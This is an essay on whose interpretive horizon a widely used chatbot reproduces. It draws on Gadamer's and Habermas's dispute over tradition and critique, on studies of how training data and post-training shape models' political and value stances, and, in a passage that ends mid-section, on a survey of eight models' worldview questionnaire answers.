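# Whose interpretive horizon should a widely used AI system reproduce?

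## What an interpretive horizon is, and how a language model comes to reproduce one

An interpretive horizon is the whole set of inherited assumptions that a person uses to make sense of things, or that a text relies on. The German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer (1900–2002) made the term central to hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation. People do not choose these assumptions one at a time and cannot inspect them all at once. The idea now has a practical use because more than a billion people take their questions to chatbots. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that learns to predict text from a very large body of human writing. A company then trains the model further to answer users. The chatbot's answers also rest on assumptions, which are either chosen by the company or produced by training without anyone choosing them.

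Suppose a user types, "Why am I poor when I work full time?" She earns 15 dollars an hour for 40 hours a week, about 2,600 dollars a month before tax, and pays 1,300 dollars a month in rent. Three answers could be consistent with all these figures and still have little in common.

One explanation of her poverty is about her choices. Her earlier decisions about schooling, jobs and where to live left her with skills that earn little, and the sensible course is to retrain or move somewhere cheaper. Another is about economic structure. Employers in her trade face no pressure to raise wages, her city has built too few homes, and she might join a union or vote for a higher minimum wage. The last is about fate or divine will. God has given her this lot, perhaps as a trial, and what matters is how she bears it and whether her better-off neighbours meet their duty to give. Many believers would reject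 this last explanation or put it differently, but it has a long history and doesn't depend on any factual mistake about her rent.

The answers differ in frame, meaning what counts as the problem, the cause and a good reason. *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science* (Zaghouani, 2026) uses the communication scholar Robert Entman's definition of framing, which is selecting some aspects of reality and making them salient in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, an explanation of its cause, a moral evaluation and a remedy.

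A factual claim can be checked on its own. A worker's payslip shows what she earns, but not whether her wage, her rent or her attitude to both is what needs explaining. Evidence can still count against a frame. If retraining rarely raised pay in her trade, telling her to retrain would be bad advice. But a person who learned this could keep the frame and recommend moving house instead.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes factual prompts, such as "What is the current immigration rate?", from value-laden ones, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" The wages question fits neither category well. It is phrased as a request for a cause, but nobody can answer it without judging which causes deserve mention. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) met the same difficulty when they sorted documents by political leaning in *What Is The Political Content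 in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They note that a plain description of a country's tax system becomes a political text with only a slight change of focus towards the system's inefficiencies.

Language models have measurable habits in how they explain people's successes and failures. *Talent or Luck?* (2025) tested whether three models attributed these outcomes more to internal causes, such as ability, or to external ones, such as luck. The smallest model relied more on external causes, and the larger two relied more on internal ones. Three models are too few to establish an effect of size, but all three leaned one way or the other.

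### Gadamer's terms

Gadamer's account begins with prejudice (*Vorurteil*, literally a judgement made beforehand). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans-Georg Gadamer* explains that he used the word neutrally. Nobody knows before examining their prejudices which ones are worth keeping, and a person who discarded them all would have no language left in which to doubt anything. The woman in the example expects full-time work to keep a person out of poverty, and without that prejudice she would have nothing to ask.

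Prejudices come from a tradition, the body of questions, interests and beliefs that earlier generations handed down. People keep a tradition alive by altering it to suit their circumstances, and even revolutionaries work with material from the tradition they attack. Gadamer claims that criticism always starts from inside a tradition. His best-known critic, Jürgen Habermas, thought this view left too little protection against ideology, which here means beliefs that are defective because of how they arose, what they conceal or whose power they sustain.

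A horizon is literally the limit of what someone can see from where they stand. Seeing anything requires standing somewhere, and the limit moves as the person walks. An interpretive horizon is broader than the frame of a single answer. It is the background that makes one frame come to mind first and another seem odd.

Gadamer describes understanding, whether between two people or between a reader and an old book, as a fusion of horizons, in which the assumptions on both sides change. In *Truth and Method* (1960), he wrote that a listener understands a speaker when they reach a shared view of the thing they are talking about. The listener does not have to enter the speaker's mind or relive their experiences. A secular economist who can list what devout people believe about poverty has not fused horizons with them, and neither has one who simply converts. He would be closer if he came to see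 obligation between neighbours as part of what poverty is about, while the believer came to see wages as something that people set and could set differently. Gadamer also did not think that openness required neutrality. "The important thing is to be aware of one's own bias", he wrote of the reader of a text. By that standard, claiming to have no standpoint does not make a chatbot more open.

### How training produces a default

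A model's default frame is the frame its answers use when nobody has asked for a particular one. It begins to form from the training text, most of which comes from the web.

Estimates of how much of the web is in English vary widely. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026, while OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism* puts it at about 20% of web pages, barely ahead of Chinese. Counting sites rather than pages may explain part of the gap. Either way, the text that models learn from is weighted strongly towards English. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimates the mix by having openly downloadable models generate 100,000 stretches of text each and counting the languages, on the assumption that a model's output mirrors what it learned from. The method is indirect,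 but the paper compares its results with the published language mix of one model, Llama 2. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that mC4, a multilingual web corpus, holds 2.7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English and 600,000 of Javanese. Its English counterpart, C4, leans heavily towards Wikipedia, patents and American news, and most of its documents date from after 2011. A model trained on such text learns about poverty largely from recent writers of English.

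Ceron and colleagues sampled the training text of three open model families and used other language models to classify the documents' political leaning. On average, only 5.4% of the documents in the main training corpora had a clear leaning, but among those, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.66 and 2.55 to one. Right-leaning texts focused on topics such as markets, taxation and Christianity, and left-leaning texts on affordable housing and minority rights. The corpora therefore contain unequal amounts of material for the different answers about wages. Across eight policy issues, the average correlation between the documents' stances and the models' stances was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. Eight issues make a small sample, and for one model the correlation was not statistically significant. The researchers also acknowledge that they have not shown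 cause, because they did not change the training text and test whether the models' stances changed with it.

Post-training follows this first stage and shapes how the model answers users. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Raters then mark the better of two answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind that raters prefer. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists limits of this method, including that the raters do not represent the public and that the data is almost entirely in English. Records of users' requests to chatbots show a similar tilt. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) audited 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a site where users compare chatbots. English accounted for 76.3% of the conversations, while English speakers make up an estimated 25.9% of internet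 users. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian each appeared once.

Bhatia and colleagues tracked how the values in models' answers changed during post-training. They asked the models 550 value-laden questions at intervals and recorded whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. For a small Llama 3 model asked about immigration, fine-tuning on WildChat, a set of real conversations with an older OpenAI model, raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, hardly changed the probability of a neutral answer but raised the probability of a supportive one by 0.15. The choice between these two popular datasets, which a developer might make for reasons unrelated to immigration, therefore changed the model's default stance on immigration.

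Training on raters' comparisons then changed the model less, because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets usually express nearly the same values. One algorithm still raised support on climate change by 0.27. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs of answers that did differ in values, this stage could reshape the model too.

These results probably don't conflict with those of Ceron and colleagues, who found that their main model, OLMo 3, leaned the same way before and after post-training. OLMo 3's fine-tuning data leaned in the same direction as its web text, with about six left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one, so fine-tuning had nothing to reverse.

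Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the mixture directly. From American survey questions on which two groups (Democrats and Republicans, for instance) give different majority answers, they built eleven training sets, in which the share of examples reflecting group 1's opinion rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They then scored each trained model by

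agreement = (answers matching group 1) ÷ (answers matching group 1 + answers matching group 2).

A model that copied a 70/30 mixture would score 0.7. On questions covered in training, models that answered directly leaned further towards the majority than their training data did, and this held for all five training sequences that Liu and colleagues used. When the models reasoned before answering, the score returned close to the mixture. On questions left out of training, the models still shifted towards the group that dominated the data, but by less. That shift is the closest these experiments come to showing a prejudice in Gadamer's sense, because the leaning was there before the question was asked.

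Such a leaning can be hard to remove. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a balanced set restored equal agreement, but direct preference optimisation, a common method of training on comparisons, left strongly partisan models almost unchanged when it used balanced data. Smaller models that learned ordinary tasks from a partisan model's output also picked up its leaning, even though the material contained no explicit opinion questions.

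Some developers also write down principles and train a model to give answers that follow them. One difficulty, which Razeghi (2026) mentions in *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, is that general principles do not determine how they apply to particular cases. A rule such as "be honest and respect the user's dignity" is compatible with all three answers about wages. Something else has to determine which one the model gives, and that may well be the assumptions it took from its training text.

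Once the model is in use, a business that builds a product on it (the operator) can add standing instructions that users normally do not see. A debt-advice service might tell it to concentrate on budgeting, a trade union to mention collective bargaining, and a church to answer in the light of scripture. Razeghi calls such instructions, together with supplied documents and statements of institutional values, "artificial horizons". The model's existing leanings can limit their effect. Liu and colleagues tried several interventions on their finished models. One, which they label "override", flipped 58% of answers in models that were neutral at both stages of training, but only 2% in models that leaned Republican at both.

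The last influence is the user's own wording. "What am I doing wrong?" invites an answer about choices, and "Why does my job pay so little?" invites one about employers. To account for this sensitivity, Ceron and colleagues put each political statement to a model in six formulations under twelve different instructions, repeating each combination thirty times, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. Changing the language of the question has less effect than one might expect. Zaghouani describes experiments in which models completing Arabic sentences about food, drink or personal names produced Western associations more often than Arab ones, even when the models had been fine-tuned for Arabic.

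### Whether a model has a horizon of its own

Some philosophers would object that a language model has no horizon. According to Razeghi, Pinell draws on Gadamer to argue that language is how a community engages with a world and hands on a tradition, and that a model has no world, understanding, community of discourse or history. Razeghi agrees that models do not understand and considers their outputs only candidate readings. In Razeghi's view, understanding belongs to people with a place in history who can answer for their interpretations.

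In *Computational Hermeneutics*, Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) argue, by contrast, that generative systems do interpret, though not in the way people do. Their reasons are that these systems work by relating each part of a text to its context, and that choices about data, human feedback and prompts all involve interpretation. They conclude that every output comes from a particular point of view, even when the interface suggests that it comes from none. Zaghouani takes a position in between, arguing that a model has a distorted horizon, made up of the statistical regularities of its corpus in place of a person's lived experience.

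Whether a language model has a horizon depends largely on how the term is defined. If a horizon requires a life in which something is at stake, a model doesn't have one, because nothing is at stake for it. But the experiments by Bhatia and Liu and their colleagues suggest that models have something close to a horizon in a weaker sense, a fairly stable set of assumptions that makes some things salient before a question is asked.

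On either reading, the woman who asks about her wages will get an answer with some frame, so the question of whose horizon a system should reproduce still arises. If Pinell is right, the assumptions in the answer are those of the people whose writing and ratings went into the model, and it matters who they were and in what proportions they contributed. If Kommers and colleagues are right, the system has a standpoint that its makers had a large part in forming.

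A fusion of horizons seems unlikely on either view. The conversation may change the user's assumptions, but it does not change the model's trained parameters unless the company later trains on the transcript.

### What scale changes

A newspaper columnist who blames poverty on bad choices also spreads a frame, but her readers see the byline, know roughly what to expect from her, and can read another columnist who blames landlords. A chatbot's reply has no byline, and it usually appears without other views beside it and addresses the reader's own circumstances.

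It also reaches many people at once. OpenAI says more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a Chinese report of 3 December that relays Bloomberg. In February the figure was 900 million. If one user in a million asked the wages question in a given week, about 1,200 people would get an answer from the same source. Many of these exchanges replace a web search, which would have returned a page of competing links. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with the head of ChatGPT's consumer product, puts search-like questions at about 20% of Google's volume.

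Because rival companies sell chatbots, each chatbot should face some of the competition that columnists face, though it is doubtful how much. Ceron and colleagues picked model families whose training data did not overlap, yet the stances expressed in the main training corpora were still very similar across the eight policy issues, with an average correlation of 0.96. They studied fairly small open models and mostly English text, so the leading commercial systems may differ from one another more. A user can also ask for another frame, but she has to know that there is one, and people seldom think to question the assumptions that make up a horizon. Developers have tried to train models that offer several frames unprompted.

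The difficulty grows when a model amplifies the majority view in its training data. If 70 of 100 columnists favour one side of an issue, readers can still find columns by the other 30. But when the models that Liu and colleagues trained on a 70/30 mixture answered directly, they sided with the majority on more than 70% of the questions their training had covered. On any one of those questions, all users who ask for the model's likeliest answer get the same side.

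## The dispute between Gadamer and Habermas over tradition and criticism

Between 1967 and 1971, Gadamer and Habermas debated how people can criticise the society that formed them. They disagreed about how anyone could tell whether people hold a majority opinion because they argued over it freely and found it convincing, or because someone with power made it risky to say anything else. The written record, from which a language model learns, can look much the same in both cases.

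Suppose the woman who works full time and still can't get by lives in a town whose one big employer is a mill. Nearly everyone there believes that people are poor because they do not try hard enough. The mill's owner also owns the only newspaper, and thirty years ago he dismissed every worker who joined a strike. She grew up with this belief and applies it to herself. Gadamer could explain how she came to hold it, and why she cannot step outside everything she has learned in order to check it. Habermas wanted to know how she could find out that something was wrong with it.

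Gadamer and Habermas were on good terms. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gadamer had pressed Heidelberg, against Max Horkheimer's wishes, to give the younger Habermas a post before he had finished his qualifying thesis. Habermas came from the Frankfurt School, a group of social theorists, led by Horkheimer, who drew on Marx and Freud to explain why people accept arrangements that harm them. Gadamer and Habermas both opposed positivism, the view that only the methods of natural science produce knowledge.

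### Authority in *Truth and Method*

Enlightenment thinkers urged people to use their own reason and to accept nothing merely on authority. In *Truth and Method*, Gadamer replied that this demand rests on an assumption, "the prejudice against prejudice itself". He thought that being inherited does not make a belief worse, but he acknowledged that inherited assumptions can do harm, and he wrote of "the tyranny of hidden prejudices" that keeps readers from understanding a tradition.

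Gadamer argued that authority rests on knowledge. It "has nothing to do with blind obedience to command", he wrote, in a passage Gall quotes in *Between Tradition and Critique*. A patient who takes a doctor's advice uses her own reason to judge that the doctor knows more about her illness than she does. Gadamer thought that people could accept a tradition in the same way.

Gadamer suggested that the passage of time often separates helpful prejudices from misleading ones. For example, critics find it easier to judge the art of a century ago than the art of their own day, because the fashions that made the older art appealing have died out.

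### Habermas's review of 1967

Habermas published his review of the book in February 1967 as part of a long survey of method in the social sciences, translated into English as *On the Logic of the Social Sciences* (1988). He used Gadamer against the positivists. A sociologist cannot even count strikes without understanding what workers mean by refusing to work. But Thomas McCarthy, who introduces the English edition, stresses that Habermas argued just as hard against the opposite extreme, a sociology that only spells out meanings. Actions are also connected in ways that the people performing them did not intend and that their tradition does not describe.

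In his argument from reflection, Habermas held that a prejudice governs someone's thinking only while she does not recognise it as a prejudice, and that she can come to recognise it by asking where it came from and what else she might have believed. He concluded that she can then reject it, and that if she keeps it, she does so for reasons, so tradition is no longer its only support. Gall explains that Habermas thought Gadamer had left no room for this because, if a person recognises an authority by standards that the same authority taught her, her recognition adds no independent support.

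First Things' *Habermas on Gadamer* relays a related objection, that children internalize authority through reward, punishment and identification with role models. The woman in the mill town absorbed her parents' opinion as they raised her, praising her when she was busy and scolding her when she was idle. She did not adopt it because she had first judged them well informed about wages.

But learning where a belief came from does not show that it is false. Children learn their multiplication tables through praise and correction too. Reflecting gives the woman a new question, and she still needs evidence about effort and wages to answer it.

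Habermas accepted that critics begin with whatever history has given them. Love of All Wisdom's *The traditional context of critique* (2016), a student paper from 2000 that its author later put on a blog, quotes his remark that reflection never leaves "the soil of contingency on which it finds itself". But Habermas insisted that critics could end up rejecting what they had inherited.

He also argued in the review that people understand their lives in the language they inherit, and that work and power alter that language in ways its speakers seldom notice. He concluded that an interpreter who attends only to what people mean will miss part of the reason they mean it, and so needs a theory of society as well. Love of All Wisdom quotes his statement that language "is also a medium of domination and social power".

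Suppose that before a mill opened in a town, people there used "work" for anything that kept a household going. Once most families lived on mill wages, the word came to mean paid work, and people said that a woman who raised four children "did not work". Nobody decided on the new meaning. A visitor could learn to use the word perfectly without suspecting that the mill had anything to do with its meaning.

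### Gadamer's reply of the same year

Gadamer answered in 1967 with "Rhetoric, Hermeneutics, and the Critique of Ideology". He thought it absurd to place work and politics outside the scope of interpretation. Anyone who explains the town's opinion by pointing to the mill is offering a further interpretation, which the townspeople can consider like any other. Gall defends this reply by arguing that Habermas misread Gadamer, who held that everything can come into language, not that everything is already in it.

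The distinction refutes the charge that Gadamer reduced society to talk. It helps less with the mill town, where the link between the mill and the meaning of "work" could be put into words but has not been. Someone would have to suspect the link and then search old newspapers and payrolls for evidence of it. Gadamer did not object to such research, but his theory gives little guidance on when to start it.

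Gadamer replied that reflection brings some assumptions to light but never all of them. In a passage that Gall quotes, he wrote that it "brings before me something that otherwise happens behind my back", and he immediately added that this was not everything. If the woman begins to doubt that effort explains income, she will still rely on assumptions about what counts as effort, what a fair wage would be and whose testimony to trust. She can question those too, but only by relying on other assumptions.

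That is a good argument against anyone who claims to have cleared away every prejudice, but Habermas made no such claim, and the woman doesn't need to either. She only needs to examine one belief that is harming her, and Gadamer's argument doesn't rule that out. The case is harder if her standards are distorted too. If she also learned from the newspaper whose testimony to trust, examining her beliefs one at a time may leave her with the same beliefs.

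Gadamer also rejected the idea that reflection always weakens authority. An adult who reflects on what she obeyed as a child may reject it, but she may also find that it was right and make it her own. He agreed that people often submit because they are powerless, but he regarded this as yielding to force. In his view, true authority exists only where people freely accept that someone else knows better.

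This definition is reasonable, but it leaves open how to tell whether an authority deserves the respect it receives. The mill owner's neighbours may sincerely believe that they respect him because he understands wages better than they do. But he has controlled what they read for thirty years, so they might respect him just as sincerely if he knew nothing. Gadamer advised looking at how authorities gain and lose their standing, which works when people can find out that an authority has been wrong. A doctor whose patients keep dying will lose the trust of the others, but an owner who prints the newspaper has some control over whether anyone hears of his failures.

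It would help to know whether people would still accept an authority if they were free to investigate it and disagree. Habermas's next essay tried to turn this question into a standard.

### Distorted communication and depth hermeneutics

Gadamer had claimed that interpretation has no fixed limits, since people can in principle reach an understanding about anything. Habermas disputed this in "The Hermeneutic Claim to Universality", published in 1970 in a volume honouring Gadamer. He argued that in an ordinary misunderstanding, people notice that something has gone wrong and can correct it by talking further. But force or repression can also produce agreement, and if the participants do not notice, further talk will not help them because its terms will still be shaped by force.

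So even a sincere agreement that has lasted for generations is not by itself a sign that people have agreed on something reasonable. Habermas called such cases systematically distorted communication. Ingram's *The Historical Genesis of the Gadamer/Habermas Controversy* quotes Habermas's complaint that Gadamer's view "promotes the fiction that Socratic dialogue is possible everywhere and at any time".

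Habermas took his model for detecting distortion from psychoanalysis. *On systematically distorted communication* (1970) treats psychoanalysis as a kind of linguistic analysis of acts and utterances that at first make no sense. For a man who misses every meeting at which his supervisor is due to assess his work, the analysis would go roughly as follows.

1. The analyst notices that the man's behaviour is rigid and that his words do not fit it. He says he values criticism, and he has a fresh excuse each time.
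2. The pattern recurs in the treatment. He starts to miss the sessions in which he expects the analyst to comment on his progress. Psychoanalysts call this transference.
3. The analyst compares the scene at work with the scene in the treatment and infers an earlier one that would explain both, perhaps a childhood in which his father's verdicts terrified him. Habermas calls this scenic understanding.
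4. A theory of development connects the scenes. The child could not bear both to love and to fear his father, so he shut the fear out of the language he shared with other people. It survived as a compulsion whose meaning he can no longer state.
5. The analyst puts this reconstruction to the patient. If he recognises it as part of his own life, he can talk about the fear again, and the compulsion should weaken.

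This is depth hermeneutics. The analyst cannot understand what the missed meetings mean without also explaining why the man misses them, and the explanation depends on a theory. Everyday interpretation, such as understanding a friend's remark, usually requires only a shared language. The test of the theory is also unusual. According to McCarthy's introduction to Habermas's survey, the interpretation finally gains support from the patient's life history continuing successfully.

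Habermas applied the model to society by treating a shared belief as the symptom and coercion as the childhood conflict. According to Ingram, Habermas held that ideology compels people to accept norms, while the needs they repress resurface as alienation and other signs of an identity crisis. In the mill town, a critic might notice that residents say dismissed workers deserve their fate, yet leave food on the workers' doorsteps after dark. She might connect this with the strike, after which parents stopped discussing wages in front of their children. If the residents recognised her account as true, they could begin to discuss wages again.

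The comparison between the critic and an analyst has weak points even if we set aside the critic's right to make it. A patient may accept an interpretation because the analyst is persuasive, and may feel better for reasons unrelated to its truth. A town has no single childhood to interpret, and some of its residents have an interest in rejecting the critic's account whether or not it is true. She can always call their refusal another symptom, but if she counts both agreement and refusal in her favour, she can't learn from their reactions whether she is right.

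### Agreement without coercion

Habermas needed an idea of undistorted communication before he could call any communication distorted. He found it in what people take for granted whenever they argue seriously. Someone who gives reasons for a claim assumes that her listeners could accept it because of those reasons, and would not have to fear for their jobs if they refused. Habermas called a conversation that fully met such assumptions the ideal speech situation. Ingram summarizes its demanding conditions as perfect reciprocity, a suspension of economic and political privilege, and freedom from the constraints of dogmatic tradition. For Habermas, a true consensus is one that people could reach and maintain under these conditions.

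Habermas did not think that any actual conversation meets these conditions. In his first major book, from 1962, he had described discussions that came closer than most, held in the coffee houses, salons and literary societies of seventeenth- and eighteenth-century Europe, though few poor people took part. Readers there learned to argue about novels and then applied the same skills to politics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*.

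In the mill town, applying the standard means asking whether the residents would still blame the poor for their poverty if nobody could lose a job for disagreeing, everyone had an equal chance to speak, and all of them could read the mill's accounts. Nobody can run this test, and different critics will predict different results. Its main use is to challenge an existing agreement. A critic who can point to the dismissals and to the ownership of the newspaper has given good grounds for not treating the town's agreement as evidence for its opinion, but she has not shown that the opinion is false or what the residents would say instead.

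### Gadamer's reply of 1971

The main texts appeared together in 1971 in *Hermeneutik und Ideologiekritik* ("Hermeneutics and the Critique of Ideology"), along with a new reply by Gadamer. According to Love of All Wisdom, he objected that Habermas's ideal of uncoerced agreement presupposes that people can recognise something as legitimate without force. Habermas had criticised Gadamer for presupposing the same thing about traditions. Gadamer thought it was itself a "dogmatic prejudice" to insist that every authority rests on coercion until the ideal is achieved.

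The charge that Habermas was inconsistent is only partly right. He assumed that free agreement is possible, and he criticised Gadamer for assuming that it already exists. A person can consistently believe that free agreement is possible and doubt that it exists in a given town. But Gadamer was right that we need specific reasons to suspect an agreement. If every agreement is suspect merely because conditions were less than ideal, then so is the agreement among the critics, and the standard no longer distinguishes the mill town from anywhere else.

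Gadamer had already raised a more damaging objection in 1967, that an analyst may look behind what a patient says only because the patient allows it. The man who misses his meetings gives his analyst this permission by going to her for help, and he can withdraw it by leaving. She has no such permission outside the consulting room. If she plays cards with friends and keeps interpreting their hidden motives, she spoils the game and they stop inviting her. Nor does any citizen have the role of doctor to the others. Gadamer concluded, in Ingram's account, that a critic who treats other people as pathological cases denies them the standing of full partners in conversation.

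Gadamer supported this with a weaker argument. He compared a society to an organism in equilibrium, which outside intervention may upset in unforeseen ways. The comparison is a sensible warning about large reforms, but it can't justify an opinion or an institution, because unjust arrangements can be stable, as the mill town's has been for thirty years.

In a new introduction to *Theory and Practice*, also from 1971, Habermas partly conceded the point about the analyst. He accepted that people who set out to enlighten others can claim only provisional superiority, since everyone involved is a participant. That protects the residents from a critic who refuses to listen to them, but someone still has to raise the subject. A patient asks for help because he suffers and suspects that the cause lies in himself. The woman suffers too, but she thinks laziness explains it, so she has no reason to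 ask anyone about the mill.

A critic can still speak to her as an equal. The critic can publish the mill's accounts, write down what the old strikers remember and argue that effort does not explain who is poor. All of this fits Gadamer's picture of conversation, and the critic can do it without a therapist's authority over anyone.

Gadamer compared social life to a game in which "nobody is above and before all others". Ingram notes that Gadamer even suggested that consumers educate the people who run the mass media through what they choose to buy. Habermas thought that corporations and political elites used the media to manipulate public opinion. Habermas is plainly nearer the truth in a town with one newspaper. Elsewhere, which of them is nearer depends on how many independent sources people have and whether they use them.

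Gadamer's account therefore leaves open how people can criticise a tradition that power is distorting now. Time might expose the town's opinion, but perhaps not within the woman's working life. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends him by arguing that people who alter a tradition as they take it over can also criticise it. But change can also serve the powerful. The owner's newspaper could restate the same opinion for each generation, first as a lesson about thrift, later as one about qualifications or having the right mindset.

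*Between Enlightenment and Romanticism* (2014) traces part of the problem to Gadamer's own development. In the late 1920s he developed an idea of reasoning through dialogue that continued the Enlightenment's project, but the paper argues that his later treatment of tradition fell short of that idea.

Gadamer could answer that he never meant to supply a method. He wrote that he was concerned with what happens to people when they understand something, whatever they want or do. Habermas was trying to build a critical social science, and Gall thinks much of the impasse comes from this difference in aims. Gall sides with Gadamer because Gadamer's idea of openness to experience explains both people's ability to criticise a tradition and the limits of that ability. But a description of how criticism happens covers bad criticism as well as good, and the woman needs a way to tell which kind hers is.

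### Ricoeur's mediation

The French philosopher Paul Ricoeur tried to reconcile the two sides in *Hermeneutics and the critique of ideology* (2016), an essay from the early 1970s. He thought philosophers could both admit that history conditions all understanding and oppose the distortions that conceal domination.

Ricoeur argued that critique is also a tradition. Habermas inherited his hope of emancipation from the Enlightenment, and Ricoeur traced it back further, to the biblical stories of the Exodus and the Resurrection. Without such an inheritance, nobody would know what to expect from a freer conversation. The Love of All Wisdom paper gives a small example. Its author, the child of a Marxist intellectual and a 1960s hippie, writes that he inherited his scepticism towards tradition from their tradition.

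Ricoeur also argued that interpretation needs distance. Habermas had defended deliberate detachment as the way to turn everyday understanding into disciplined inquiry, while Gadamer feared that it would produce alienated understanding. Ricoeur pointed out that every written text already involves distance, because it outlasts the situation it was written in and reaches readers the writer never imagined. Those readers can compare the world it describes with their own, and may discover illusions about themselves in doing so. Criticism can therefore begin within reading, without a separate theory of society.

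For the woman in the mill town, this is a more practical way out than waiting for time to pass or for a theorist to arrive. Her town has inherited more than one set of ideas. If its church has kept an old teaching that employers owe their workers a living wage, she can use that teaching against the newspaper without pretending to stand outside the town's traditions. She might also use a novel about another mill. But this works only if such resources have survived. The owner can also quote scripture on idleness, and Ricoeur's argument does not settle which part of an inheritance should prevail.

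The remaining disagreement between Gadamer and Habermas was smaller than their polemics suggest. According to Love of All Wisdom, both wanted criticism rooted in a tradition, but Habermas thought that people could ultimately reject what a tradition claims, while Gadamer thought that they could only change it. Each side also gained from the exchange, according to Misgeld in *Modernity and Hermeneutics*. Critical theorists could see what they shared with hermeneutics only because Habermas had taken up part of Gadamer's approach, and Gadamer fully developed the Aristotelian side of his thought mostly after the debate.

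### Habermas's later theory

Kaplon (2008) observes in *Psychoanalysis in the Writings of Jürgen Habermas* that Freud practically disappears from Habermas's work after the mid-1970s. *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981) begins with people talking to reach an understanding. Whoever asserts something in such a conversation implicitly claims that it is true, that she has the right to say it and that she means it. A listener may reject any of these claims and ask for reasons, and the speaker must be ready to give them.

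Habermas contrasts this with strategic action, in which someone tries to get a result from other people, for instance by threatening or deceiving them. If the mill owner says that wages are fair, a resident can ask him why. If the owner responds by mentioning the strikers he dismissed, he has stopped giving reasons, and the resident can notice this without a theory of repression.

In a 1982 preface to his early survey, Habermas described the change as a turn from the theory of knowledge to the theory of communication. He no longer expected to found the social sciences on a theory of language, which he had promised to do in 1970.

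The new theory resolves much of Gadamer's complaint about the analyst. A person can ask a neighbour for a reason without diagnosing him, and the person asking has no higher rank than the person answering. The theory is less helpful to people who don't know there is anything to ask about. Habermas kept systematically distorted communication in the theory as a kind of strategic action in which people deceive themselves as well as others. He died in March 2026 without returning to the problem of detecting it in as much detail as before.

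### Two questions for a system that answers everyone

The dispute gives no reason to think that a widely used AI system can answer from outside all traditions. Gadamer denied that anyone could, and even Habermas thought that critics reason from their own historical position. A company can find and change some of the assumptions in its model's answers, for example by measuring how often the model blames poverty on bad choices. But its staff would judge the results by their own ideas of a fair explanation, which they also inherited. A reply that listed several explanations side by side would have the same limitation, since someone has to decide which ones to include.

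What right, then, does such a system have to call someone's frame distorted? Suppose the woman tells a chatbot that she is poor because she is lazy. If it replied that her town had taught her to think so, it would be taking the analyst's position towards someone who hadn't asked for analysis, and it might have no information about the strike or the newspaper. If it accepted her explanation and advised her to work harder, it would be repeating an opinion that she may never have been free to reject, and it would do the same for every other user who held it.

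## Eight models answer a worldview survey

A company needs to know what its chatbot already assumes before it can decide which horizon the chatbot should reproduce. Researchers can learn some of this by giving models psychological questionnaires designed for people. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave two such questionnaires to eight models from six companies: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B. They use "worldview" to mean beliefs about what reality is and how it works. This is close to an interpretive horizon but narrower, because a questionnaire covers only assumptions that someone has already put into words.

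Each model answered each questionnaire ten times. The researchers sent every question separately, so a model could not adjust an answer to fit its earlier ones. At first, they did not ask the models to play any role.

### Beliefs about the world as a whole

The Primals Inventory has 18 general statements about the world, for example that most things in it are good. Respondents choose one of six replies, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", scored from 0 to 5. Psychologists had already collected answers from 5,171 adults, which give a human average for each of the four scales.

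| Scale | What a high score means | Statements | Human mean | Human standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | The world is a good place overall | 15 | 3.35 | 0.73 |
| Safe | It is cooperative and mostly harmless | 6 | 2.88 | 0.91 |
| Enticing | It is beautiful and worth exploring | 7 | 3.83 | 0.77 |
| Alive | Events have a purpose behind them | 5 | 3.01 | 1.15 |

On average, the models scored below the human mean on all four scales. The gap was largest for Alive and smallest for Enticing. The low score on Good adds little to the other results, because all 15 of its statements also belong to one of the other scales.

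The result for Alive bears on the woman who works full time and asks why she is poor. One statement on that scale is that everything happens for a reason and on purpose, and someone who believes God gave her this lot would agree. The models agreed with such statements less than the human respondents did, so they may also be less likely to offer her that explanation. But two of the five statements are about the respondent personally, including one that the universe needs them for something important. A model may reject those two because post-training taught it to deny having feelings or a destiny, regardless of how it would explain other people's lives.

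The models' scores also varied around their average. Claude Opus 5 came close to the human mean on Good, Safe and Enticing, while GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap model, scored lowest on Good and Safe. Eight models are too few to show whether larger ones generally give less gloomy answers. The models still differed from one another less than people do, so a population that took its outlook from these eight systems would have a narrower range of outlooks than the 5,171 adults had.

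Those adults chose to take the questionnaire, and most were English speakers living in the United States. As Lopez-Sola and colleagues acknowledge, they don't represent humanity as a whole. People elsewhere may see the world as more dangerous than these respondents did, in which case the models' answers could be closer to theirs.

The published questionnaire may have been in the models' training text, so the researchers rewrote all 18 statements and ran the test again. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.99, which suggests that the wording of the statements had little effect.

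### Positions the models share and dispute

The second questionnaire covers more of what separates the three explanations of the woman's poverty. Its 42 multiple-choice questions have 119 possible positions in total and are based on a scheme by the psychologist Mark Koltko-Rivera. Some questions allow more than one choice.

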